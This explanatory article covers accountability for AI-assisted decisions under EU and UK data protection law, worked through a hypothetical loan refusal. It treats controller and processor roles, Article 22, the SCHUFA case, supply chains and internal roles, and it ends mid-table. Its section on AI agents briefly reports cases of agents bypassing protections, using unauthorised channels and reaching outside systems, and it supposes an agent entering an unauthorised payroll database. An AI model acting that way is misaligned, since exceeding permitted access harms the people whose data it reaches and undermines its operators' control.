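# Accountability for AI-assisted decisions under data protection law: responsibility, evidence and a human contact for challenges

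## What accountability means in data protection law

In data protection law, accountability means that an organisation using people's personal data must comply with the law's basic principles and be able to prove that it does. The rule is in Article 5(2) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The United Kingdom kept it in the UK GDPR after leaving the EU. The rule covers every use of personal data and does not mention artificial intelligence, but AI has made it harder to satisfy. When a model's output helps to decide whether someone gets a loan or a job interview, one company may have built the model, another may have chosen how to use it, and the employee who signs the decision letter may not understand either company's choices.

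### Who is who in a refused loan

In a hypothetical case, someone applies to a lender in an EU country for a loan of €8,000. The lender sends the application to a software supplier, whose model estimates a 31% probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The lender turns down anyone above 25%, so it refuses the loan.

The applicant is the *data subject*, the person whose data the lender uses. The lender wanted a score, picked this supplier and set the cut-off, so it is the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The supplier is a *processor* as long as it handles the data on the lender's behalf and on its instructions. If the supplier also uses the applications for its own purposes, such as developing products for other customers, it becomes a controller for that use.

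Some organisations must also appoint a *data protection officer* (DPO), who independently advises on and monitors compliance (Articles 37 to 39). The lender's DPO can advise on the scoring system and check how staff run it, but the lender remains responsible for complying. The *supervisory authority*, the public regulator for data protection, enforces the law. In the UK this was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) until 30 September 2026, when a new Information Commission took over its role and powers (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The regulator's publications still use the initials ICO.

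The refusal is an *AI-assisted decision*, a decision about a person in which an AI output plays a part, whether or not a human also decides. It is also a *solely automated decision* if nobody at the lender took a meaningful part in it, and special rules apply when such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The lender has to account for the refusal whether or not it was solely automated.

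### Complying, and being able to show it

Article 5(1) of the GDPR lists the principles that a controller must follow. The controller must use personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, for specified purposes, and only as far as necessary for those purposes. It must keep the data accurate and secure, and must not hold it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Article 5(2) adds that the controller "shall be responsible for, and be able to demonstrate compliance with" these principles.

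Article 24 requires the controller to put technical and organisational measures in place to ensure that it complies and can demonstrate this, and to review and update them where necessary. A technical measure might be software that logs which version of a model produced a score, and an organisational one might be a written procedure for refusals. The measures required depend on the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing and on the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. A lender that scores every applicant has to do more than a florist with a list of delivery addresses. Following an approved code of conduct or holding an approved certification can help demonstrate compliance, but neither is sufficient proof on its own.

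A controller can keep full records and still fail to comply, or comply and be unable to demonstrate it. Suppose the model returned 31% because someone had entered the applicant's monthly income as annual income, and the lender logged every step. The lender can show exactly what happened, including that it used inaccurate data. Now suppose the data were right and the lender treated the applicant properly, but it overwrote the old model version and kept no copy of the letter. It may have followed every principle in Article 5(1) and still have broken Article 5(2), because it cannot demonstrate its compliance. The controller bears the burden of proof in a dispute, so the missing records hurt the lender, not the applicant.

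In the case of the wrongly entered income, a complete file lets someone outside the lender find the mistake, which helps an applicant who knows only the one-line refusal in the letter. The file does not excuse a bad decision, but its use in finding mistakes is relevant to the common complaint that accountability rewards paperwork.

### From the OECD guidelines to the GDPR

The idea is decades older than the GDPR. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines on privacy and the flow of personal data across borders. Paragraph 14 made the data controller accountable for complying with measures that give effect to the guidelines' other principles. According to the explanatory memorandum, the controller decides about the data and benefits from their use, so it should not escape this obligation merely because another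 party, such as a computer service bureau, processes the data for it.

The same principle applies to a software vendor as to a service bureau. Buying or licensing a third party's AI system does not move responsibility for a decision to the vendor, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on AI in online advertising, extends this to software that acts with some autonomy, holding that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by having an AI agent run a campaign. The regulator also expects organisations to obtain evidence about the systems they buy, and not to rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. The lender in the loan case therefore cannot answer a question about the 31% just by forwarding it to the supplier.

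The EU's first general data protection law, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, required the controller to ensure compliance with its principles but imposed no general duty to demonstrate that compliance. The Article 29 Working Party, the advisory group of European data protection regulators at the time, addressed this gap in its Opinion 3/2010 on the principle of accountability. It concluded that the principles were sound as written but too often failed to affect what organisations did from day to day. It proposed a new provision requiring controllers to adopt appropriate and effective measures to put the principles into practice, and to demonstrate this to the supervisory authority on request.

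Controllers already had to obey the law, and the Working Party itself accepted that much of its proposal was implicit in existing rules. The proposal changed the point at which a regulator could ask about compliance. Under a bare duty to comply, a regulator typically looks for a breach after something has gone wrong, whereas the proposal would let it ask a controller with a clean record to show how it ensures compliance.

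The GDPR adopted both parts and went a little further. Article 5(2) requires the controller to *be able* to demonstrate compliance, so the evidence must exist before anyone asks for it. The article does not limit this duty to requests from the supervisory authority, and it leaves open who else may ask.

### Accountable to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about public institutions and kept the definition narrow on purpose, because "accountable" had become a loose word of praise for any well-run body.

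In the loan case, the actor is the lender as an organisation. Bovens pointed out that so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that outsiders struggle to identify who is to blame, and that one solution is to hold the organisation as a whole to account. The GDPR does this by placing the duty on the controller.

As for the forums, the ICO's *The principles to follow*, a chapter of its guidance on explaining AI decisions, identifies others inside the organisation, external bodies such as regulators, and the individuals about whom the organisation decides. Courts belong on the list too. These forums differ a good deal in what they can do:

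- **Colleagues**, including the board and the DPO, can ask more detailed questions than any outsider and can stop a system before it refuses anyone. Most of them also share the lender's commercial interests, and the DPO's independence is there partly to offset this.
- **The supervisory authority** fits Bovens's definition completely. It can demand documents, find an infringement, order changes and impose a fine.
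- **Courts** can give a binding judgement and award compensation, but only once somebody brings a case.
- **The data subject** can ask for information and, for some decisions, can contest the outcome. An applicant cannot punish a lender, and has to go to the regulator or a court for that.

The applicant, who has the most at stake, is therefore the weakest of the four forums in Bovens's terms. This makes the quality of the lender's letter more important, because an applicant who gets no explanation has little to put into a complaint, and the stronger forums may never hear of the case.

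The definition also helps distinguish accountability from three related ideas. The first is *transparency*, which concerns what people can see. The ICO treats it as a separate principle, under which an organisation should make its use of AI obvious, before the decision where possible, and explain the decision meaningfully. A lender could publish an excellent description of its scoring and still have nobody who must answer for a particular refusal. It could also keep flawless records for the regulator but tell applicants almost nothing, which would make it accountable to the regulator without being transparent to applicants.

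*Moral responsibility* is about who deserves praise or blame. An engineer at the supplier who knew of a flaw and kept quiet may deserve blame, although the GDPR does not entitle the applicant to an account from that engineer. The lender may have to account for an error that no individual could have foreseen. The model itself can be neither morally responsible nor accountable. The ICO observes in the same chapter that people cannot hold an AI system directly accountable for its outcomes.

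*Legal liability* is exposure to a sanction or a claim for damages. In Bovens's scheme, it is one of the possible consequences at the end of the process. Accountability begins when the lender is still choosing a model. The lender can fail at it without having harmed anyone, whereas compensation under the GDPR requires damage.

### The ICO and Turing list

The accountability principle leaves controllers to work out the practical steps for themselves. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, published in May 2020, is one detailed official attempt to set out those steps for AI. It comes from the ICO, which is the UK's data protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The first of its three parts defines concepts and types of explanation, mainly for data protection officers and compliance teams. The second shows technical teams how to build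 a system they can explain. The third is for senior management and covers roles, policies, procedures and documentation.

Four principles underlie the ICO's guidance: be transparent, be accountable, consider the context, and reflect on the impact of the system. The ICO ties each principle to questions that an organisation should be able to answer. The questions on transparency cover the model's reasoning and its data, and those on impact cover fairness, safety and wellbeing. Accountability calls for a "responsibility explanation", which sets out who is accountable at each stage of design and deployment, through what mechanisms, and how the organisation has made the whole process traceable and auditable. The stages run from defining the outcome that the model should predict to delivering the explanation, and they include buying in a system. The guidance therefore covers a lender that uses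 a supplier's model from the day the lender starts comparing suppliers.

"Be accountable" covers five items. Two concern assigning responsibility. The organisation should identify who manages and oversees the explainability of the system and give someone ultimate responsibility for it, and it should designate a capable person whom people can contact to query or contest a decision. The other three concern justification and evidence. The organisation should make reasoned choices about designing and deploying models that it can explain to the people affected, take steps to prove that it weighed these matters and that the system reflects the results, and show that it gave people explanations.

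The ICO explains only in general terms how much of this is law. It says that the principle extends a GDPR requirement, that organisations must meet the GDPR, and that the guidance helps them towards best practice beyond it. In newer documents the regulator uses the words "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice, as Rijo (2026) notes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, but it does not label the five accountability items this way. The following division is based on comparing each item with the GDPR's articles.

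| Item | Legal duty behind it | Good practice on top |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for explainability | Appropriate organisational measures (Article 24) | A named person with ultimate responsibility |
| Designate a capable human contact | Contact details of the controller and any DPO (Articles 13 and 14); human intervention on request for certain solely automated decisions (EU Article 22, UK Article 22C) | A capable contact for every AI-assisted decision |
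| Justify design choices | Data protection by design (Article 25); a data protection impact assessment, or DPIA, before high-risk processing (Article 35) | Explainability as a criterion of its own in choosing a model |
| Prove that these considerations took place | Ability to demonstrate compliance (Articles 5(2) and 24) | Records of explainability choices beyond what that proof needs |
| Show that people received explanations | Proof that the controller gave the information the law requires (Article 5(2) with Articles 12 to 15; UK Article 22C) | Proof of explanations that the law does not require |

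Law and good practice differ most on the human contact. The lender must always tell the applicant how to reach it, but a general mailbox can satisfy that duty. Good practice is to provide a contact who understands the score and can get the decision changed. The GDPR's special rules give the applicant a right to human intervention, which is a person's review of the decision afterwards at the applicant's request, only when the decision was solely automated and its effects were serious enough. If a loan officer took a meaningful part in the refusal, providing a capable contact is good practice, but these rules don't require it.

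The GDPR requires a lender to build data protection into its system and, for high-risk processing, to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that covers necessity, risks and safeguards. Parts of the DPIA will be hard to write if the lender cannot explain its model. This gives the lender a reason to choose an explainable model, although no article of the GDPR requires it to prefer a simple model over a complex one.

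The items in the right-hand column are less optional than they appear. A lender does not break a rule merely by naming nobody as responsible for explanations. But when the authority asks which organisational measures the lender took under Article 24, it will need to show some, and a named person with a written remit is simple to arrange and easy to show.

### Which texts apply in December 2026

The GDPR and the UK GDPR are both binding law and impose the same duty in Article 5(2), but they now differ on solely automated decisions. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old rules on these decisions with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The new rules allow organisations to make solely automated decisions in more circumstances and set out safeguards for the people affected.

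The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's guidance has not been updated to reflect the 2025 Act, and carries a notice that it has been under review since the Act became law on 19 June 2025. It was never a statutory code, so departing from it is not in itself a breach, and it has no official standing for a lender in the EU. It is still useful as a breakdown of what accountability for an AI-assisted decision involves.

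The ICO has published only draft guidance on the new UK rules for solely automated decisions, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), dated 31 March. The ICO (2026) took comments on it until 29 May. Arnold & Porter expected the final version in the summer of 2026, but on 13 November the ICO was still describing its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in preparation, puts the project at the drafting stage and gives "Winter 2026" for publication. The previous version stays available until the ICO finalises the new one, but it describes rules that Parliament has since replaced. For now, a UK lender has to work from the statute, with the draft as the best indication of how the ICO interprets it.

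Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, but put no new duties on businesses. Once the code exists, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, and the regulator will have to have regard to it in enforcement. Arnold & Porter contrast this with the weaker force of ordinary guidance. In spring 2026 Leiu expected the code before the end of the year, but by August Arnold & Porter expected it in 2027. A call for evidence on AI agents, which Rijo reports ran from 8 October to 20 November, will feed into the code and includes accountability among its six themes.

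The EU's AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, which include systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness, such as the supplier's model. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published a week earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. For stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, the new Article 113 of the AI Act sets the date at 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk systems embedded in products follow on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation. The Act's general application date did not change (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026), so provisions without their own date have applied since August 2026. Until December 2027, a lender in the EU that has to account for a score of 31% will do so mainly under the GDPR. From then on, the AI Act's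 requirements on matters such as logging and human oversight will also apply.

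## Which decisions and which organisations the duties cover

The GDPR's accountability duty applies to AI-assisted decisions however small the model's part or minor the outcome. For example, a shop that uses a model to choose which customers receive a 5% voucher must be able to show that the data was accurate and that it used the data lawfully. The rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the outcome apply only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

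The loan refusal meets the condition about effects because its effect on the applicant is significant, though not legal. A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an authority cancels a benefit. Refusing a loan changes neither, but it may stop the applicant from replacing a car they need for work. Recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. Whether the applicant has the extra rights therefore depends on what part a person played in the refusal.

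That gives a lender an incentive to place an employee at the end of an automated process. If clicking "confirm" were enough to make the decision count as human, the lender could avoid the higher tier of duties without changing any outcomes.

### A prohibition in the EU, permission in the UK

Article 22(1) of the EU GDPR gives the data subject "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with significant effects. The article prohibits such decisions even if the person does not invoke the right. The Article 29 Working Party interpreted it this way in guidelines it revised in February 2018, and the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this interpretation in 2023. A controller may take such a decision only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

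The UK no longer has a general prohibition on solely automated decisions with significant effects. Under section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a controller may take them as long as it has a lawful basis for using the data and puts safeguards in place. Restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. For these decisions, a controller also cannot rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a basis that Parliament created for purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies.

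| | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Permitted with safeguards |
| Grounds | Contractual necessity, authorisation by law, or explicit consent | Any lawful basis except a recognised legitimate interest |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest with a basis in law | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest combined with contractual necessity or legal authority |
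| Meaning of "solely" | Not defined in the article | No meaningful human involvement in taking the decision |

A lender in the EU may refuse applicants by score alone only if one of the three exceptions applies. A UK lender can rely on its legitimate interest in avoiding bad loans, if that interest outweighs the applicant's. Both must give the applicant a way to obtain human intervention and contest the refusal. Because the UK lender no longer needs a special reason to automate the decision, UK applicants depend more on these safeguards, which apply after the decision is made.

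In UK law, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no *meaningful* human involvement in taking it, even if a human was present. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour. A predicted 31% risk of default is profiling, so a refusal based on little else is more likely to count as solely automated. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not involve meaningful human involvement.

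The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who clicks "confirm" without reading has had that opportunity, so the rule would not apply to the decision. Under the UK GDPR, a lender cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions this way.

EU regulators reached a similar position by interpreting the law. In the 2018 guidelines, the Working Party required the oversight to be more than a token gesture. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. These criteria concern the officer's powers and information, so a lender can check them before it refuses anyone.

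### When the score is the decision

In the loan case, one company produces the score and another sends the refusal. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court of Justice had to decide which of these acts is "the decision".

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the case, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the outlines of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only provided information and that its customers took the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ took the authority to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.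 That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The Court answered on 7 December 2023 by working through the article's three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court gave it a meaning broad enough to include calculating a probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, and no human took part in it.
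3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applied for a loan, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases.

It concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score about a person and a third party "draws strongly" on that score in making, carrying out or ending a contract with that person.

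The Court was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, OQ could not have demanded from SCHUFA the meaningful information about the logic involved that Article 15(1)(h) guarantees for automated decisions. The bank would have owed OQ an explanation, but generally could not have given one because it had not built the score. The Court set out what information Article 15(1)(h) requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025.

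The reasoning closes that gap, but it makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers use the score. The same score is a solely automated decision if a bank follows it almost mechanically, but not if the bank treats it as one document among ten, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it. The Court also gave no percentage for "draws strongly".

In the hypothetical loan case, the gap is smaller because the lender is the controller for both the score and the refusal. *SCHUFA* matters more directly if the supplier runs its own credit database and sells the same score to many lenders. The supplier would then be taking its own decisions under Article 22 and would need one of the three exceptions.

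UK courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because it was given after the UK left the EU's legal order. Article 22C covers decisions taken "by or on behalf of a controller", so a lender cannot avoid the duties by having its supplier issue the refusals. The article does not settle whether a credit agency's score can be a decision when a bank formally makes the choice.

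### Three ways to use a score

Suppose first that the lender has an officer look at every application, and that the officer has followed the score every time. A careful person may agree with an accurate model, so perfect agreement does not prove that the officer did nothing. But if the officer sees only the score and spends 20 seconds on each of 5,000 applications, there is no meaningful involvement under either the UK definition or the Working Party's criteria. In the EU, the lender also faces a difficulty under *SCHUFA*, because always refusing applicants with high scores is strong evidence that the lender draws strongly on the score.

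An officer who overrules the model in 2% of cases is harder to classify, partly because the 2% could be a share of the model's refusals or of all applications. A lender that reports only the percentage therefore shows very little. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications, of which 2,000 score above the cut-off for refusal. If the officer overrules 2% of those 2,000, 40 people get loans the model would have denied, and 98% of high scores still end in refusal. That is close to the "almost all cases" on which the Court relied. If the officer overrules 2% of all 10,000 applications, and every change favours someone above the cut-off, 200 people get loans and one in ten of the model's refusals is reversed.

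Even the better figure does not settle an individual case, because the UK definition concerns human involvement in the particular decision. If the officer skipped an applicant's file, careful review of 200 others does not change that applicant's position. A low rate may also mean either that the model is accurate or that the officer rarely checks the files. A lender can find out which by adding test files with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many the officer catches.

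Finally, suppose the score only determines the order in which an officer reads the applications. The officer reads every file in full without seeing the score, and a low-priority applicant waits two days instead of one. The ordering is automated, but its effect is slight, so only the general duties of accountability apply to it. Ordering has a much greater effect when some applications are never read. If an employer receives 400 applications, ranks them with a model and reads only the top 50, it rejects the other 350 people without human involvement, even if a recruiter carefully reads those 50.

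Organisations often combine these arrangements. A lender might automatically approve everyone below the cut-off and send only the rest to an officer. Those approvals are also solely automated decisions. Neither the EU nor the UK GDPR expressly requires the effect to be unfavourable. An applicant approved automatically at a high interest rate may therefore have the right to contest the terms, while an applicant refused after an officer's thorough review does not. The UK's separate rules for police and other law enforcement bodies cover only *adverse* effects.

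### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU may change its rule on solely automated decisions. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. This package is separate from the amending law that postponed parts of the AI Act. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed where one of the three existing exceptions applies. It would also let a controller rely on contractual necessity "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

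AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised the proposal as a move away from the general ban. On its own, the reworded opening changes less than this criticism suggests, because a decision outside the three exceptions would still be unlawful. However, courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might interpret conditions for a permission more generously. The sentence about contracts has a more immediate effect. At present, an applicant can argue that automation was not necessary for the loan because an officer could have read the file, but that argument would fail under the Commission's text.

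Governments negotiating in the Council of the EU resisted the change at first. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed that text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), an April lobbying letter in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that the second compromise was practically the same as the current article and so failed to make the rules on fully automated decisions fit for the future.

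By 21 May the governments were working on a middle position. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised compromise text, restored the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision and kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. But its recital on Article 22 stated that a controller may automate a decision under the contract exception even if a human could take it. A further draft by the Council of the EU (2026) in June kept both elements in the recital. Under this approach, people would keep the right in its familiar form, and lenders would get most of the benefit of the Commission's sentence about contracts.

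The governments' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on a final law cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that Parliament was due to settle its position in February. Until an agreed text takes effect, a lender in the EU has to comply with Article 22 as it stands.

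### Which organisation has to answer

The GDPR assigns the roles of controller and processor according to what organisations do, whatever their contract calls them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained in Guidelines 07/2020 that a processor can choose practical details, such as which software to use, without becoming a controller. The controller must decide the essential means, such as which data to use, about whom and for how long.

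*Joint controllers* determine the purposes and means together. Article 26 requires them to agree on who will perform which duties and to make the essence of the agreement available to data subjects, who may nonetheless exercise their rights against any of them. The Court of Justice held in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a case about a company's Facebook page, that joint responsibility need not be equal responsibility. In *Fashion ID* (2019), on a shop that had embedded Facebook's "Like" button in its website, it held that the shop was a joint controller only for the operations whose purposes and means it helped determine. A single company can thus have different roles for different steps. The supplier of the score might be any of the following:

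| What the supplier does | Its role | Who answers to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Scores applications only as the lender instructs | Processor | The lender |
| Also uses the applications to develop products for other customers | Processor for scoring, controller for development | The lender for the score and refusal, the supplier for the development |
| Decides with the lender why and how to score applicants | Joint controller | Either of them for the scoring, the lender for the refusal |
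| Sells scores from its own credit database | Separate controller | The supplier for the score, the lender for the refusal |

Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance, and it must have a binding contract with each. The contract must require the processor to act only on documented instructions, assist with data subjects' requests, provide the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits. A processor that goes beyond its instructions and determines the purposes and means itself becomes a controller for that processing under Article 28(10).

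If the supplier hired the cloud host that stores the applications and runs its model, the host is a sub-processor, meaning a processor engaged by another processor. The supplier needs the lender's authorisation to use the host, must pass on the same data protection obligations by contract, and remains fully liable to the lender if the host fails to meet them. The host could not explain the 31% score to an applicant who wrote to it, because it knows neither what the score means nor why the lender set its cut-off at 25%. But it may hold the only log of which version of the model ran that day.

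Companies misjudge these roles, sometimes in their own favour. In November 2024 the ICO published the results of its audits of companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools. It made almost 300 recommendations and found that some providers had described themselves as processors when they were controllers. When a provider that trains its product on job applicants' data makes this mistake, it does not accept that it owes those applicants anything.

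### Supply chains in which nobody sees everything

Even correct labels may not be enough. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argued in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that several organisations increasingly share the work of building and running a system, rather than one doing it all, as is usually assumed. One company may supply a general-purpose model, another adapt it, a third host it and a fourth use the output, with data passing between them. The outcome depends on how all these parts work together, and no company controls the whole.

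They described an "accountability horizon", the point in the supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. The lender knows its supplier and may know the supplier's cloud host, but it probably does not know who labelled the data used to train a model three contracts away. A few large technology companies also occupy several positions in many chains, which lets them set the terms on which smaller companies use their services. The lender can therefore be the controller in law without having the knowledge to explain the system or the power to change it.

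One reply is that the GDPR addresses this problem through contracts. Article 28 entitles the lender to information and audits, and the supplier must impose equivalent obligations on the companies it hires. Before signing, a lender can ask for test results, the model's documented limits and notice of every update, and it can reject the deal if the supplier refuses. On this view, the lender is ignorant because it carelessly bought a product it could not explain, and the applicant should not bear the consequences.

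This works well with the lender's direct supplier, because the lender is paying it and a supplier that wants to sell to regulated lenders has reason to provide evidence. It works less well with companies further up the supply chain. A small lender has no leverage over a global cloud company's standard terms, and Article 28 applies only to companies that process personal data on the controller's behalf. A developer that trained a general-purpose model and then delivered a copy of it does not process the lender's applications, so the article gives the lender no right to audit it.

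Some problems also arise during an AI system's development, where purchasers cannot fix them. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reported that the UK regulator, the ICO, considers current training practices an obstacle to developers' own compliance with data protection law and is raising the matter with the government. Two years of scrutiny had led ten developers, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, to change or promise to change how they handle personal data. Work with an eleventh, xAI, is on hold because the ICO has opened a formal investigation into its Grok chatbot. A regulator can obtain such changes from a developer when a lender with 30 employees cannot, and the changes benefit every organisation further down the supply chain.

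The Council's May and June drafts of the Digital Omnibus offer a modest remedy. They would extend the duty of data protection by design, which now binds controllers, to processors for the services they offer. Under the accompanying recital, the controller remains solely responsible for determining the purposes and means of processing. Suppliers would have to build more compliant products, and the lender would still be responsible for choosing and using them.

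Cobbe, Veale and Singh are right that no company in a long supply chain can give a complete account, but the applicant rarely needs one. To contest the refusal, they need to know which data the lender used, what role the score played and why 31% was too high. The lender and its supplier can together establish all of this. The limits of the lender's knowledge matter more when the fault lies in the model, for example if its training data made it systematically overestimate the risk for people who had recently moved to the country. The lender might notice the pattern in its refusals but be unable to find the cause.

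### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, often using other software. For example, if a lender tells an agent to verify an applicant's income, the agent might search the web, query a database and write to an employer without the lender approving each step.

The agent cannot take over any of the roles described above. Under Article 4 of the GDPR, only a person, public authority, agency or other body can be a controller or processor, and "agency" means an organisation, not software. According to Stan, Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in October 2026 that the autonomy of AI agents was "not an excuse for poor compliance". He made the statement as the ICO sent enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections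 or used unauthorised channels, and some had reached the systems of outside organisations such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Cases like these are hard to fit into the definition of a controller. If the lender's agent enters a payroll database that nobody authorised it to use, the lender is probably still the controller. It did not choose that source, but it chose the purpose, verifying income, and used a tool that had the access and freedom to go wrong. The developer is likely to be a processor if it runs the agent on its own servers for the lender, but it may have no role under the GDPR in that search if it only supplied software that the lender runs. Article 28(10) does not fit well, because it is aimed at a processor that pursues purposes of its own, and an agent that malfunctions may serve no purpose that either company had.

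The ICO's call for evidence on agents let organisations tell the regulator how they divide responsibility in practice. The test for solely automated decisions applies to agents with little difficulty. If a lender's employee writes an agent's instructions in January and the agent refuses a loan application in March, the employee has taken no part in that refusal. The refusal is a human decision only if someone at the lender considers the applicant's case before the letter goes out.

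## Assigning responsibility inside the organisation

The lender has to answer for the refused loan, but individual employees chose the supplier, set the cut-off at 25% and have to reply when the applicant writes in. A *named internal responsibility* is a written assignment of such a task to a particular person or post. Colleagues then know who must be ready to answer questions about the task, but the legal duty stays with the lender, as controller.

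The National Law Review reported that, under the EDPB's draft Guidelines 07/2020, an organisation cannot escape a controller's obligations by appointing an employee to run the processing and designating that employee as the controller. A head of lending who approves the scoring system acts for the lender, which is responsible for the approval. However, an employee who uses the data for private purposes, such as a loan officer who looks up a neighbour's income out of curiosity, can become a controller for that use.

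A lender gains no protection from fines by leaving the responsible people unnamed. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that an authority may fine a company without first attributing the infringement to an identified individual, provided the company acted intentionally or negligently.

### Four tasks and five roles

The lender needs to name a person for each of four tasks. Whoever *owns the decision* decides whether to use a score at all, where to set the cut-off and when to suspend the system. Whoever *builds or buys the model* makes sure that it works and that people can explain its outputs. Whoever *monitors compliance* checks all of this against the law and the lender's own policies. Whoever *answers the data subject* tells the applicant why the lender refused the loan and passes any challenge to someone who can act on it. In a small firm one person may have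 several of these tasks, but whoever monitors compliance cannot also own the decision, because nobody can independently check their own choices.

*What explaining AI means for your organisation*, the third part of the ICO and Turing guidance, divides the work of explaining AI among five roles in its chapter *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*. The *product manager* sets the requirements for the system, including the explanations it must produce, and stays responsible for it until the organisation retires it. The *development team* collects the data, builds and tests the model, and extracts explanations from it. The *implementer* is the employee who uses the model's output to make a decision, such as a loan officer, and must weigh it with the other evidence. *Compliance teams*, including the DPO, check the system against the law and internal policy. *Senior management* has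 overall responsibility for ensuring that the system is explainable enough for the people it affects.

These people need different depths of understanding. The ICO suggests that the DPO and senior management should expect the product manager to assure them that the system provides the right level of explanation. A DPO who deals directly with a complainant needs to know in more detail how the organisation reached the decision, and needs training in how to explain it. The December 2019 consultation draft from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute did not mention these assurances. They are a useful addition, but they make the DPO and senior management depend on a product manager who probably wants the system to go live. A DPO can reduce that dependence by picking a few past refusals and asking the development team to explain them.

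Senior management is also a group, so giving it overall responsibility does not identify a responsible person. Each director can assume that another has read the test results. The 2019 draft was more specific. It recommended that an organisation's policy identify the person or role with "overarching responsibility" for explainability, who would also monitor and enforce the policy.

Another gap appears when the lender fully automates its refusals. The implementer's role exists only where a human takes part in the decision. Without an implementer, nobody on the ICO's list deals with applicants as part of their ordinary work, so the lender has to give that task to somebody else.

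For the refused loan, a medium-sized lender might assign the work like this:

| Task | Person | What they must be able to explain | If the supplier built the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the decision | Head of consumer lending (senior management) | Why the lender uses a score and refuses above 25% | Also why it chose this supplier |
| Specify and maintain the system | Scoring manager (product manager) | What the model predicts, where it is unreliable and what reasons it can give | Also what the supplier must provide under the contract |
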